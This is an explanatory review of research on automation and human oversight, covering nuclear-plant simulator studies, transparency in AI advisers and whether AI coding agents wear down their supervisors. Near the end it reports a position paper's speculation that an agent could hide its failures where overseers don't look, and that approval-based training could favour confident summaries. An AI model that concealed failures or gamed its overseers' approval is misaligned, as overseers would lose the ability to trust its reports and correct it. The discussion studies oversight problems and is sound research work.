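Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals doing complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they analysed an experiment in which eight licensed crews carried out operating procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. During each scenario, a valve failed to close. Situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the valve.

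Two other simulator studies, reported in Jamieson and Skraaning's (2018) *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also fail to support the lumberjack effect. In one, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not significantly affect SA, workload or the handling of failures. In the other, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for signs that operators lost track of the plant and identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, they concluded that the expected deterioration was absent.

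Jamieson and Skraaning conclude from such results that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are "essentially unpredictable", as they argued in a 2018 exchange with Kaber. If so, we may learn little about a control room from a simple laboratory task, however many students take part.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment with the crews did not test the lumberjack effect properly, mainly because the valve failed but the computer support did not. A crew with more support should handle a valve failure better if the support is still working. The lumberjack effect predicts that the crew will do worse when the support itself is wrong, and the valve failure could not test that.

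They also criticise the SA measure, a questionnaire about how important operators thought various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that scores on the questionnaire changed with the scenario in other work at the same laboratory. The questionnaire therefore measures something, but that may not be what crews knew when the valve stuck.

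The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation increased, a statistically significant trend. Self-ratings are a weak measure of SA, but experienced crews may notice that they are less involved before their performance suffers. Wickens and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks.

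Jamieson and Skraaning maintain their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use three aviation safety events to argue that automation failure should not be defined too narrowly. They are right that real failures are more varied than an aid that suddenly stops working. For example, a bad sensor can feed wrong data to software that is otherwise working as designed. But a stuck valve is still different from bad advice, because the crews in the simulator could still rely on their procedures.

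### Expertise, realism, interface or too few crews?

Expertise does not always protect operators, though it might help because professionals know what a plant should be doing and may check it without being told. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested an icing decision aid with commercial pilots in a simulator. The pilots did better with the aid when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The evidence on expertise from the plant simulator studies is also less clear than it seems, because the 2018 presentation describes the participants in one study as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

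Realistic tasks could also matter because control-room crews have colleagues, alarms and established procedures that might make up for one person's loss of awareness. However, the realistic studies also tend to have professional participants and small samples, so these explanations are hard to separate. Among the other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite for complex work, a 2009 drone experiment had six participants and a 2007 experiment had three at each level of automation. Samples this small provide little evidence about whether realism removes the trade-off.

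The sample of eight crews was also small. If more automation worsened the handling of failures by 0.8 times the standard deviation of that change across crews, conventionally a large effect, a simple comparison of two levels would still miss it about half the time. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that similar experiments at the same laboratory detected the expected effects, but those effects may have been larger. Low power cannot explain why SA scores rose, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05) and came from the disputed questionnaire.

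A good interface might also prevent the loss of awareness. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens said that transparency can reduce the problems of a high degree of automation. A procedure display that shows each completed step might have kept the plant crews informed, but the experiment with those crews varied the degree of automation, not the quality of the display. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display quality, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

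The type of failure and the small number of crews explain the lack of a decline in performance better than expertise does. The crews had working support when the valve stuck, and with so few crews, the experiment could easily have missed even a large effect. Realism and interface quality remain possible explanations, but no experiment here varied either one while holding the other factors constant. Johnson (2025) still calls the trade-off clear, which is fair for routine performance in the laboratory but too strong for SA and for professional crews.

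The dispute matters for adaptive automation because a system that responds to overload increases the degree of automation when its operator is busiest. If the software that checks the drone video makes a mistake then, the transporter has little time to notice. An adaptive system may therefore reduce the total time people spend under high automation but still expose them to its mistakes when those are hardest to catch.

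## Does showing task context or machine reasoning improve judgement?

When the software that checks the drones' video makes a mistake while the transporter is busy, he is more likely to catch it if he can see what its advice is based on. Many AI advisers give only a conclusion. If the software texts him "Use the west entrance", he can't tell whether the advice is good, so he has to follow it, ignore it or go and look.

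One remedy is to show him the task context, meaning the facts the adviser used, such as the position of the cracked beam and the latest picture of the west entrance. Another is to explain the machine's reasoning, for example that the west route is longer but avoids the east corridor.

Showing task context and showing machine reasoning help people catch different mistakes. Suppose rubble has fallen at the west entrance since a helmet camera last passed it. A timestamped picture might make the transporter suspicious, but the adviser's explanation would sound as sensible as before. If the adviser has the right facts but ranks routes by length instead of safety, an explanation would reveal the mistake, while the facts alone might not. Facts also help only people who can interpret them. The transporter can judge a picture of a doorway, but probably not an estimate of the load on a beam.

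Explanations of a machine's reasoning are harder to produce than facts about the task, because the machine already has those facts as input. Early rule-based AI programs such as MYCIN could list the rules they had applied, but the National Academies committee notes that people often found these lists unsatisfactory. Neural networks cannot produce such a list.

### The Mars landing experiments

The most direct tests of showing context come from the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 90 people played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Each participant decided ten times whether to land a probe or abort, with no time limit. They needed no relevant experience.

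Each time, participants saw six charts of the planned descent, showing variables such as speed, heating and acceleration, with the safe and dangerous ranges shaded. They made a provisional decision, saw a recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer" and then made a final decision. The researchers had scripted the recommendations, which were always right in this experiment.

Two-thirds of the treatment groups saw the task context before the charts. Three screens showed the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Participants judged whether conditions were safe or risky, then saw the computer's conclusion. The control groups went straight to the charts. Showing the context well before the advice gave people a chance to form their own view.

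*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) added a phase with 90 participants in which the computer was right only 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, but participants did not know this. The researchers chose 60% because earlier work suggested that automation starts to cause problems for people when its reliability falls below about 70%. The paper's other phase has the same test statistics as the 2022 experiment, so it is evidently the same data and not a replication.

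| Agreement with the computer | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision, computer always right | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| Final decision, computer always right | about 90% | about 90% |
| Provisional decision, computer right 60% of the time | 60–75% | 55–70% |

When the computer was always right, agreeing with it meant being right, so context improved people's provisional decisions (p = 0.0001). The advantage disappeared in the final decisions because people without context caught up by following the advice. The 2022 paper calls this over-reliance, but following an adviser that is always right is sensible. People with context also had fewer decisions to change. Someone who goes from 75% agreement to 90% has changed at least 15 decisions in 100, while someone who goes from 88% to 90% may have changed only two, even if both trust the computer equally.

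The unreliable computer provides a better test. When it was wrong, people shown task context were less likely to end up agreeing with it (p = 0.0006). This is the best evidence in the series that context helps people resist bad advice, though people with context still ended up agreeing with very roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations.

People with context reported more effort and mental demand than people without it. They found the task less frustrating when the computer was reliable, but frustration did not differ significantly when it was unreliable. Context did not significantly change how much people trusted the computer's abilities in either phase.

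Both papers describe the results as improvements in shared SA, but they measured it crudely, by agreement with the computer. Two people can agree on a decision for different reasons, or by luck. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the experiment could not directly measure the awareness of people who saw no context. A question that every group could answer, such as what was most likely to go wrong during the descent, would have been a better measure.

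Besides facts, the context groups saw the computer's rating of the conditions, which was always correct, even when the computer's later recommendation was wrong. If it rated the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, people may have noticed the contradiction without understanding the weather. Separating the effect of the facts from that of the rating would require a group that saw the three screens without the rating.

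### Context compared with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare showing people context, an explanation, both or neither. The analysis covered 180 people, and the computer was again right 60% of the time. The explanation was a single sentence, shown with the recommendation, that cited two or three of the charts as reasons.

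People given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Those given context, an explanation or both were right about 80% of the time, with no significant difference between these three conditions. Final agreement with the computer did not differ significantly across the four conditions (p = 0.11).

Overall agreement is a poor guide to good judgement, though. The paper treats 60% as ideal because the computer was right 60% of the time. But someone who accepted 60% of its recommendations at random would also reach that figure. If *a* is the share of right recommendations a person ends up agreeing with and *w* is the share of wrong ones, then

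share of correct decisions = 0.6a + 0.4(1 − w)

The person who accepts at random agrees with 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so only 52% of their decisions are correct. A group that is correct 80% of the time and agrees with 40% of the wrong recommendations must agree with about 93% of the right ones. Its overall agreement is then 72%, which is further from the supposed ideal than the random person's, although its decisions are much better.

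Srivastava and Feigh conclude that people given context rely less on the computer than people given explanations, and are better at pinpointing when it errs. They base the claim about reliance on the finding that people who got only an explanation changed slightly more of their decisions to match the computer's. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the differences between the four conditions, but its F statistic (3.47) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence.

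Changing a decision to match the computer is also not necessarily over-reliance, since the computer was right more often than not. Context could improve the provisional decision, but the explanation arrived only afterwards, so it could affect decisions mainly by influencing whether people changed their minds. One would therefore expect more changes with the explanation. To show over-reliance, the researchers would have to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

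The claim about pinpointing errors has less support. The computer failed in specific weather, so the researchers could have asked participants when they thought it was unreliable, but the paper reports no such measure. When the computer was wrong, participants agreed with it less if they had either remedy.

The comparison has other limits. The data for the context condition and for the condition with neither remedy came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants between those conditions and the new ones. The explanations were also unusually helpful when the computer was wrong, because they cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation, and participants could see this by looking at the charts. Bad advice would be harder to detect if the explanations were plausible.

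Showing task context and showing machine reasoning each increased mental demand by about the same amount, compared with showing neither. Both also added time, but a separate requirement that some participants rate each of the six charts added the most.

On this evidence, for novices with plenty of time, context is about as good as a short explanation. That is still useful to designers, because providing context doesn't require anyone to work out how the model reached its answer. Srivastava and Feigh point out that some popular explanation methods can give very different results after a small change in the input, which would make them confusing in an emergency.

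### The three levels of transparency

Other researchers have asked how much of a machine's reasoning to display. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which follows Endsley's three levels of SA. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model and its main experiments.

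At level 1, the machine shows what it is doing, including its goals and plans. At level 2, it shows why, including the constraints it has considered. At level 3, it shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. For the transporter, level 1 might be a route to the west entrance drawn on the map, level 2 a note that the east corridor is unsafe, and level 3 an estimate that he will reach the medic in four minutes, with a 70% chance that the way is clear.

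One experiment tested these levels with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display. The most basic showed the robot's plans, and the others successively added its reasons, predictions and uncertainty. The researchers measured SA with questions like those in SAGAT.

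People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included predictions than when it showed only plans and reasons. The effect was modest, and the display version explained about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between versions. The test questions were about the robot, so higher scores do not mean that people knew more about the threats around them. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because people who can see the robot's expected arrival time can read the answer from the display when asked when it will arrive.

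Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested whether transparency improves decisions. Students directed unmanned vehicles in simulated missions to defend a base. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The National Academies committee quotes the improvements from each level to the next.

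| Added to the display | Correct use of the software's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, added to plans | +11% | +12% |
| Predictions and uncertainty, added to reasons | +2% | +14% |

Neither workload nor response time increased. The gain in rejecting bad advice matters most for safety, but if the figures are percentage points, an extra 14% of three missions is less than half a mission per person.

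Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display and separated predictions from uncertainty, which Mercado and colleagues had introduced at the same time. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, and workload again did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues on classifying targets, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but increased decision time and workload. Transparency can therefore slow decisions, although it does not always do so. The delay could matter more to a medic whose way out is about to collapse than to someone planning a patrol.

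### When an explanation makes things worse

More information sometimes led to worse decisions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment. An assistant called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. One group received only the suggestion. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group received the suggestion, the reason and the age of the information, for example one hour.

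In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested alternative. When RoboLeader gave reasons for its suggestions, participants were less likely to accept wrong ones and chose better routes, with no increase in workload. Participants who were also shown the age of the report performed about as badly as those given no reasons, and they reported more trust in RoboLeader than those given reasons alone.

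The likely explanation is that the age of a report is ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened. The picture of the west entrance would have the same problem. If the display shows only that the picture is 20 minutes old, the transporter has to work out whether anything relevant has happened since. A note that nobody has checked the entrance since the beam moved would be easier to use.

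In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and showing RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on whether they accepted bad advice. Differences between participants mattered more. When the display included reasons, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency towards complacency did better than those with a high tendency. The 2018 article suggests that the reasons may even have worsened the high-tendency group's performance.

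The two convoy experiments fit the Mars results well. In both tasks, explanations helped people who lacked facts about the situation, but people who already had the facts gained little from also getting an explanation. This may be partly because explanations often contain task context. RoboLeader's reason for changing the route, "Dense fog ahead", is also a fact about the road.

This would not hold in every task. In the base-defence experiment, the people had facts that the software lacked. An explanation of which considerations the software had used could help them notice what was missing, and a list of facts about the base would have been less useful. Designers should therefore ask whether the person or the software lacks information. The adviser should show the transporter the beam if he doesn't know about it, but if the adviser has no record of his injury, it should show that its route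 assumes he can climb stairs.

### How often does situation awareness improve?

In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies that varied the level of transparency, including early reports of the robot, base defence and convoy experiments. Although the SAT model is named for SA, only one of the five studies measured it. In that study, SA improved when the display showed reasons and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty. Across the five studies, reasons generally improved performance, though further information made it worse in some. Transparency had no clear effect on response time or workload.

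Wickens and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2022 review of 15 studies. According to the National Academies committee, they found significant support for using transparency to reduce the harm from being out of the loop. This finding is relevant to adaptive automation, but it does not mean that all 15 studies found improved SA. The committee warns that studies differ widely in what they count as transparency, and that researchers still need to learn which information is most useful in real time.

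Showing the machine's uncertainty is the hardest choice to make a rule about. It helped in the base-defence task but not in the robot task, perhaps because people choosing between two plans can act on a doubt about one of them, while people keeping track of a robot may be unable to use the extra information. Its effect on trust also varies. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two experiments, found that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty. This could be good, because people should not trust a machine more after learning that it is unsure.

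### Displays for now and explanations for later

Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, argues that displays and explanations serve different purposes. A transparent display covers the present and the near future, so it supports SA while people work. An explanation mainly covers why the machine acted as it did, so it improves the mental model that people bring to the next decision. The National Academies committee makes the same distinction. It expects displays to matter most under time pressure, and both displays and explanations to affect decisions when people have time to study them.

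Researchers disagree about when to provide transparency. Some argue that live displays matter more when a machine keeps learning, because people's mental models of it go out of date. The committee also cites Christopher Miller's contrary view that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to review an AI system's performance. He would provide transparency before a mission, through training, planning and briefings, or in a review afterwards. A rescue crew, for example, might learn before entering the building that the adviser's map is unreliable in dust.

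The Mars experiments are consistent with the committee's view, but they do not test it under time pressure. Explanations helped as much as context did, but participants had unlimited time. In the convoy experiments, people had a heavy workload, and a reason a few words long helped them make immediate decisions when other information was scarce. So an explanation can be given during the task, rather than afterwards, if it is short enough to use at once. The SAT model is based on the same assumption, since it puts the machine's reasons on a live display.

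Sorting information by when people can use it is more useful than sorting it by whether it is a fact or a reason. For example, the transporter's display should show "East corridor unsafe" during the rescue, but a comparison of all the routes the adviser considered can wait for the debriefing.

These experiments did little to test the other half of Endsley's claim, that explanations build better mental models for later, because they measured decisions while the explanations were still available. A better test would give one group explanations over several missions, then remove them and ask both that group and a group that had never seen them to predict when the adviser would fail. If the first group had learned the adviser's weaknesses, its predictions should be more accurate.

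Explanations can also make people trust a system more without giving them any meaningful new information, according to studies cited by the National Academies committee. The committee draws on John Lee and Katrina See's model of trust, in which people can judge a speaker by familiar signs of expertise as well as by the speaker's reasoning. An adviser that uses a pilot's vocabulary may therefore gain some of the trust people give to pilots, even if its argument is unsound.

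This is a particular concern with language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. The explanation may not describe how the model reached the recommendation. The advisers in the Mars and SAT experiments gave brief reasons from a fixed set, so those results may not apply to language models. A test with a language model should include wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations and compare the explanations with a plain display of the facts.

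Designers can also provide information before the system recommends anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots handling diversions in a realistic setting. It compared the usual approach, in which software recommends an airport, with continuous support for the pilots' own decision-making. Continuous support helped the pilots reason forward from the situation and think beyond the system's limits, but it was vulnerable to disruption. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. Their comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping pilots gather information quickly.

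## How do people lose track of what an adaptive system is doing?

A display or an explanation helps only people who are paying attention to it. People who supervise reliable automation tend to pay less attention over time, whether or not the automation adapts. If it does adapt, its behaviour can also change while they aren't watching.

### Watching instead of doing

Researchers often trace the out-of-the-loop problem to a 1995 article by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites it for the loss of situation awareness and the loss of manual skill, either of which can hurt an operator's performance when they have to take over after a breakdown. Many researchers assumed that a medium degree of automation would be the best compromise because it keeps the operator partly involved. Few studies had tested this systematically, and their results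 were mixed.

Experimenters study this problem by making the automation fail. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people performed a simulated control task at different levels of automation. Each level divided four jobs differently between the person and the computer: monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured the resulting drop in performance. In the 2014 meta-analysis, performance after a failure tended to be worse when the automation had been doing more.

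Lecture slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, distinguish between noticing that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. Passive monitoring can make people worse at both. The transporter has to judge every dark shape when he searches the drones' video himself, but he only has to watch marks appear when software does the searching.

Even a small active part in the task may help. In the simulated flights of *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the computer or the pilot released the weapon, depending on the condition. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they controlled the release. This shows that they were more alert, but not that they would have noticed a target the computer had misidentified.

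### The hardest part of the job, with less practice

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which often means taking over in abnormal conditions. Taking over requires skills that need practice, but the machine now does most of the work that used to provide that practice.

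An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring the plant may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

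Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. According to Bainbridge, those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If the engineer in the collapsed building had left the beams to a monitoring system for an hour, a ten-minute warning would not give him time to build up the same understanding.

The operator must also watch the machine, which is hard in a different way. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Hinss and colleagues describe a newer experiment in which prolonged work made people worse at directing their attention deliberately, though striking events still caught it as well as before. A tired transporter might therefore still react to an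 alarm but stop looking for casualties that the software had missed. The half-hour limit would be a poor guide to the medic's attention, because she is busy with a patient.

Alarms are the usual answer to poor vigilance, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

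Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure, Bainbridge warned, by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose the engineer puts a self-adjusting prop under the cracked beam. The prop extends as the wall sinks and keeps the beam level, so he sees nothing wrong until the prop reaches its full length and the beam drops.

Bainbridge drew on studies of process plants and flight decks but reported no new experiment. The article doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade or establish whether the whole system becomes less safe. If failures become rare enough, people could get worse at handling them and still have fewer accidents.

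### How much is a second check worth?

People can also miss a machine's mistakes when they are alert and the evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong because it gave no alert, despite evidence to the contrary. The commercial pilots who did worse when their icing aid was wrong may have made the first error. The transporter would make the second if he saw a hand under the rubble but moved on because the software had not marked a casualty.

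In a hypothetical building with 100 hazards, the transporter would miss 20 and the adviser would miss 10. If they check independently, the transporter would miss a fifth of the 10 hazards the adviser misses, so only 2 would go unnoticed. If he stops checking, all 10 of the hazards the adviser misses would go unnoticed.

| What the transporter does | Hazards missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Checks everything, and his misses are unrelated to the adviser's | 2 |
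| Checks everything, but misses half of what the adviser misses | 5 |
| Checks half of the hazards, and his misses are unrelated to the adviser's | 6 |
| Stops checking | 10 |

The figure of 2 depends on their misses being unrelated, which is unlikely if the transporter and the adviser use the same video. Dust that hides a hole from the software will probably hide it from him as well. Suppose he misses 5 of the 10 hazards that the adviser misses, instead of 2, and 15 of the other 90. He still misses 20 and the adviser still misses 10, but the number they both miss has risen from 2 to 5. If he missed all 10 of the hazards that the adviser misses, his checking would add nothing, however careful he was. To detect this overlap, a developer has to record which hazards each one misses, because testing the person and the software separately won't reveal it.

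Relying on the adviser is reasonable, since 10 misses is half of what the transporter would miss alone. The danger is that whoever planned the search expected only 2. Skipping the checks also matters less as the adviser improves. If it missed only 1 hazard in 100, the crew would miss 1 without his checks and 0.2 with them. Bainbridge's irony would still apply, because he would get almost no practice at catching the adviser's mistakes, but the crew would be much safer than with the weaker adviser.

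### When the system changes its behaviour

The calculation assumes that the transporter knows whether the adviser is checking. With an adaptive system, he may not.

Suppose an operator and a piece of software take turns checking video for casualties. When the operator is checking, tapping a shape marks it as a casualty. When the software is checking, tapping a shape dismisses the software's mark. If the software takes over and the operator doesn't notice, he may tap a casualty to report it and delete the report instead. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one configuration of the system but is wrong in the current one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

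People can have poor mental models of automation even when its rules stay the same. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation did something unexpected. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86% across the events.

An adviser that responds to the transporter's workload would be harder to predict, because he cannot see the estimate that triggers the change. The separate thresholds that keep help from repeatedly switching on and off also make it harder to predict. If help starts at a workload of 70 and stops at 50, then at 60 the software may or may not be checking the video, depending on which threshold his workload crossed last. The system can therefore be in different modes at two moments that feel the same to him. If the software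 also learns or receives updates, a correct mental model can become wrong without any mistake on his part.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incidents and simulator studies of airline crews. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their mental models of the system, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Adaptive automation is designed to act without immediate instruction, so users' mental models and the system's feedback matter more.

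Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from what the aircraft did, not from the displays. The aircraft might, for example, fly past the point where it should have started its descent, and by then there may be little time to recover. In the rescue, the transporter might not learn that the software had stopped checking until somebody found a casualty in a room he had assumed was clear.

Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that the adviser pauses its checks because it estimates that the transporter has time to look, but he doesn't notice the pause and keeps relying on the adviser. Ten of the 100 hazards appear during the pause, and the crew misses them all. Even if he and the adviser check everything else independently, they miss 2% of the other 90, which brings the total to about 12. The adviser alone would have missed only 10 if it had checked throughout.

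These changes often come at a bad time. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which the need to monitor and communicate rises as a situation becomes more unusual, critical or fast-moving. Clumsy automation adds work at the same moments. Being handed a task is a form of task switching. In most of the experiments reviewed by Hinss and colleagues, switching impaired performance more as people tired over one to three hours, although one found no such increase. Time to prepare made switching easier, but a system that responds to sudden changes may not be able to give people that time.

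Automation surprises are common in ordinary flying, though most are harmless. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and reported that a pilot experiences about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases were typical, this would happen to a pilot less than once every three years on average. But a survey can count only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so it would miss a mode change that nobody noticed because it happened not to matter.

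Researchers also disagree about what a surprise is. One model compares what a person understood with what they should have known. Another, the sensemaking model, holds that people continually interpret what they see and are surprised when events stop fitting their interpretation. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation surprise*, compared the two models using a field survey and found that the sensemaking model fitted the data. This agrees with Dekker's objection to explaining accidents by a "loss of SA". To understand the transporter's mistake, an investigator should ask why it was reasonable for him to believe the software was still checking, as well as what he failed to notice.

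### What the adviser leaves out

An ordinary alarm stays silent when no reading has passed the threshold, so its silence is fairly easy to interpret. A context-driven adviser may also stay silent because it has rated a warning irrelevant, inferred that the medic already knows, or delayed the warning until a better moment, and the medic can't tell which reason applies.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the building has 100 stretches of corridor, 20 of them unsafe, and an ordinary alarm warns her about 18 of the unsafe ones with no false alarms. It is silent about the other 82 stretches, of which 2 are unsafe, or 1 in 41. A context-driven adviser with the same sensors withholds 6 of the 18 warnings because it estimates that she already knows about those dangers. It is therefore silent about 88 stretches, of which 8 are unsafe, or 1 in 11. The filter spares her six needless interruptions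 if its estimates are right, but if three are wrong, she will walk into three dangers that the alarm would have warned her about, with no sign that the adviser had detected them.

The adviser can also misread the context and send wrong advice. "Stay with your patient, the engineer is on his way" is persuasive because it mentions the medic's patient and a colleague who might plausibly be coming. But if the adviser has mistaken the engineer's retreat from the beam for a walk towards the medic, the message could keep her in a corridor that is about to collapse. A siren that went off for no reason would not give her false details to rely on. Wrong advice may plausibly be more persuasive when it fits the situation, since explanations can raise trust without adding meaningful information, but a direct test would have to compare it with equally wrong generic advice.

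Tailored messages can also leave teammates with different understandings of the situation. Everyone in the building hears a siren and knows that the others have heard it too. A text to the medic gives her the same warning, but the transporter can't tell from it whether she received it. If he got a similar text, he may assume that she did too and not radio her. If he didn't, he may think her sudden departure is a mistake. When she then radios him to "use the other exit", they may think of different exits.

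In the ASIST missions with swapped marker legends, some teams settled on a common meaning for the markers, so people can repair such a mismatch if they have enough evidence that it exists. Messages tailored to each role remove some of that evidence, unless the display also shows who else received a warning.

### Do AI agents wear down the people who supervise them?

A coding agent plans a change to a program, edits files, runs tests and asks for approval along the way, often faster than its user can read. The user has to judge both the result and the actions that produced it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that under these conditions "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper supports this claim with evidence from other studies and reports no experiment of its own.

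Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that users cannot examine everything an agent produces, so users rely on quick judgements. As approval requests keep coming, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the agent's. Both changes make them less likely to catch a serious mistake.

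Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that older automation did not have. Developers often train language models on human feedback and may evaluate agents by how often users approve their work. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make users even less likely to check carefully. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also hide its failures there. The paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility and does not show it happening in a deployed agent.

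The direct evidence for approval fatigue is limited. The paper's sources for it are an engineering post by Anthropic, a working paper, a website with no named author, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising unmanned vehicles. Studies of programmers provide more detail, although they are small.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers in the Philippines whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. Each used an agent called Cline to write a script that found a particular Excel file and copied its data. The engineers paid close attention while planning the task. Once Cline started generating code, two of them looked away from the laptop until it showed results or prompted them for input. Afterwards, without looking back at the code, none could correctly say how many functions the script had,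 and only two understood what the first function did.

The engineer whose remark became the paper's title also noticed inconsistencies in the output and had Cline correct them. He skipped the text but checked the result, which may be a good use of time for a small script. A programmer might also forget the number of functions after writing the code by hand, and nobody in the study wrote it by hand for comparison. The study shows attention falling within a single short task, but it can't show that using the agent made anyone a worse engineer.

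Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used agents daily. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues' position paper, developers in the same study also took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The position paper partly builds on its own authors' work, since Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

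Tests are a good second check if they catch mistakes that the agent misses. But an agent that misunderstands a request may write both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. The tests will then pass despite the mistake, so relying on them protects the developer less than it seems to.

The interviews also contain evidence that oversight does not always decline. Developers restricted what agents could do before giving them a task, planned the work with them, watched them as they ran and reviewed the results afterwards. These habits suggest that experienced users can shift their effort to where it is most useful, although interviews cannot show how many mistakes they still miss.

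Several agents working together would make supervision harder. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can spread before anyone sees it. They also describe how unclear roles can turn people into passive button-clickers, who become complacent and lose situation awareness. Detailed explanations are meant to help, but they can give overloaded users more to read and push them towards accepting whatever the system recommends. The paper is a synthesis of research from several fields, and its model of how these risks interact is conceptual and left for others to test.

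Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting may be harder. Their evidence of lasting harm comes from other activities, including an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study measured how well people supervise agents.

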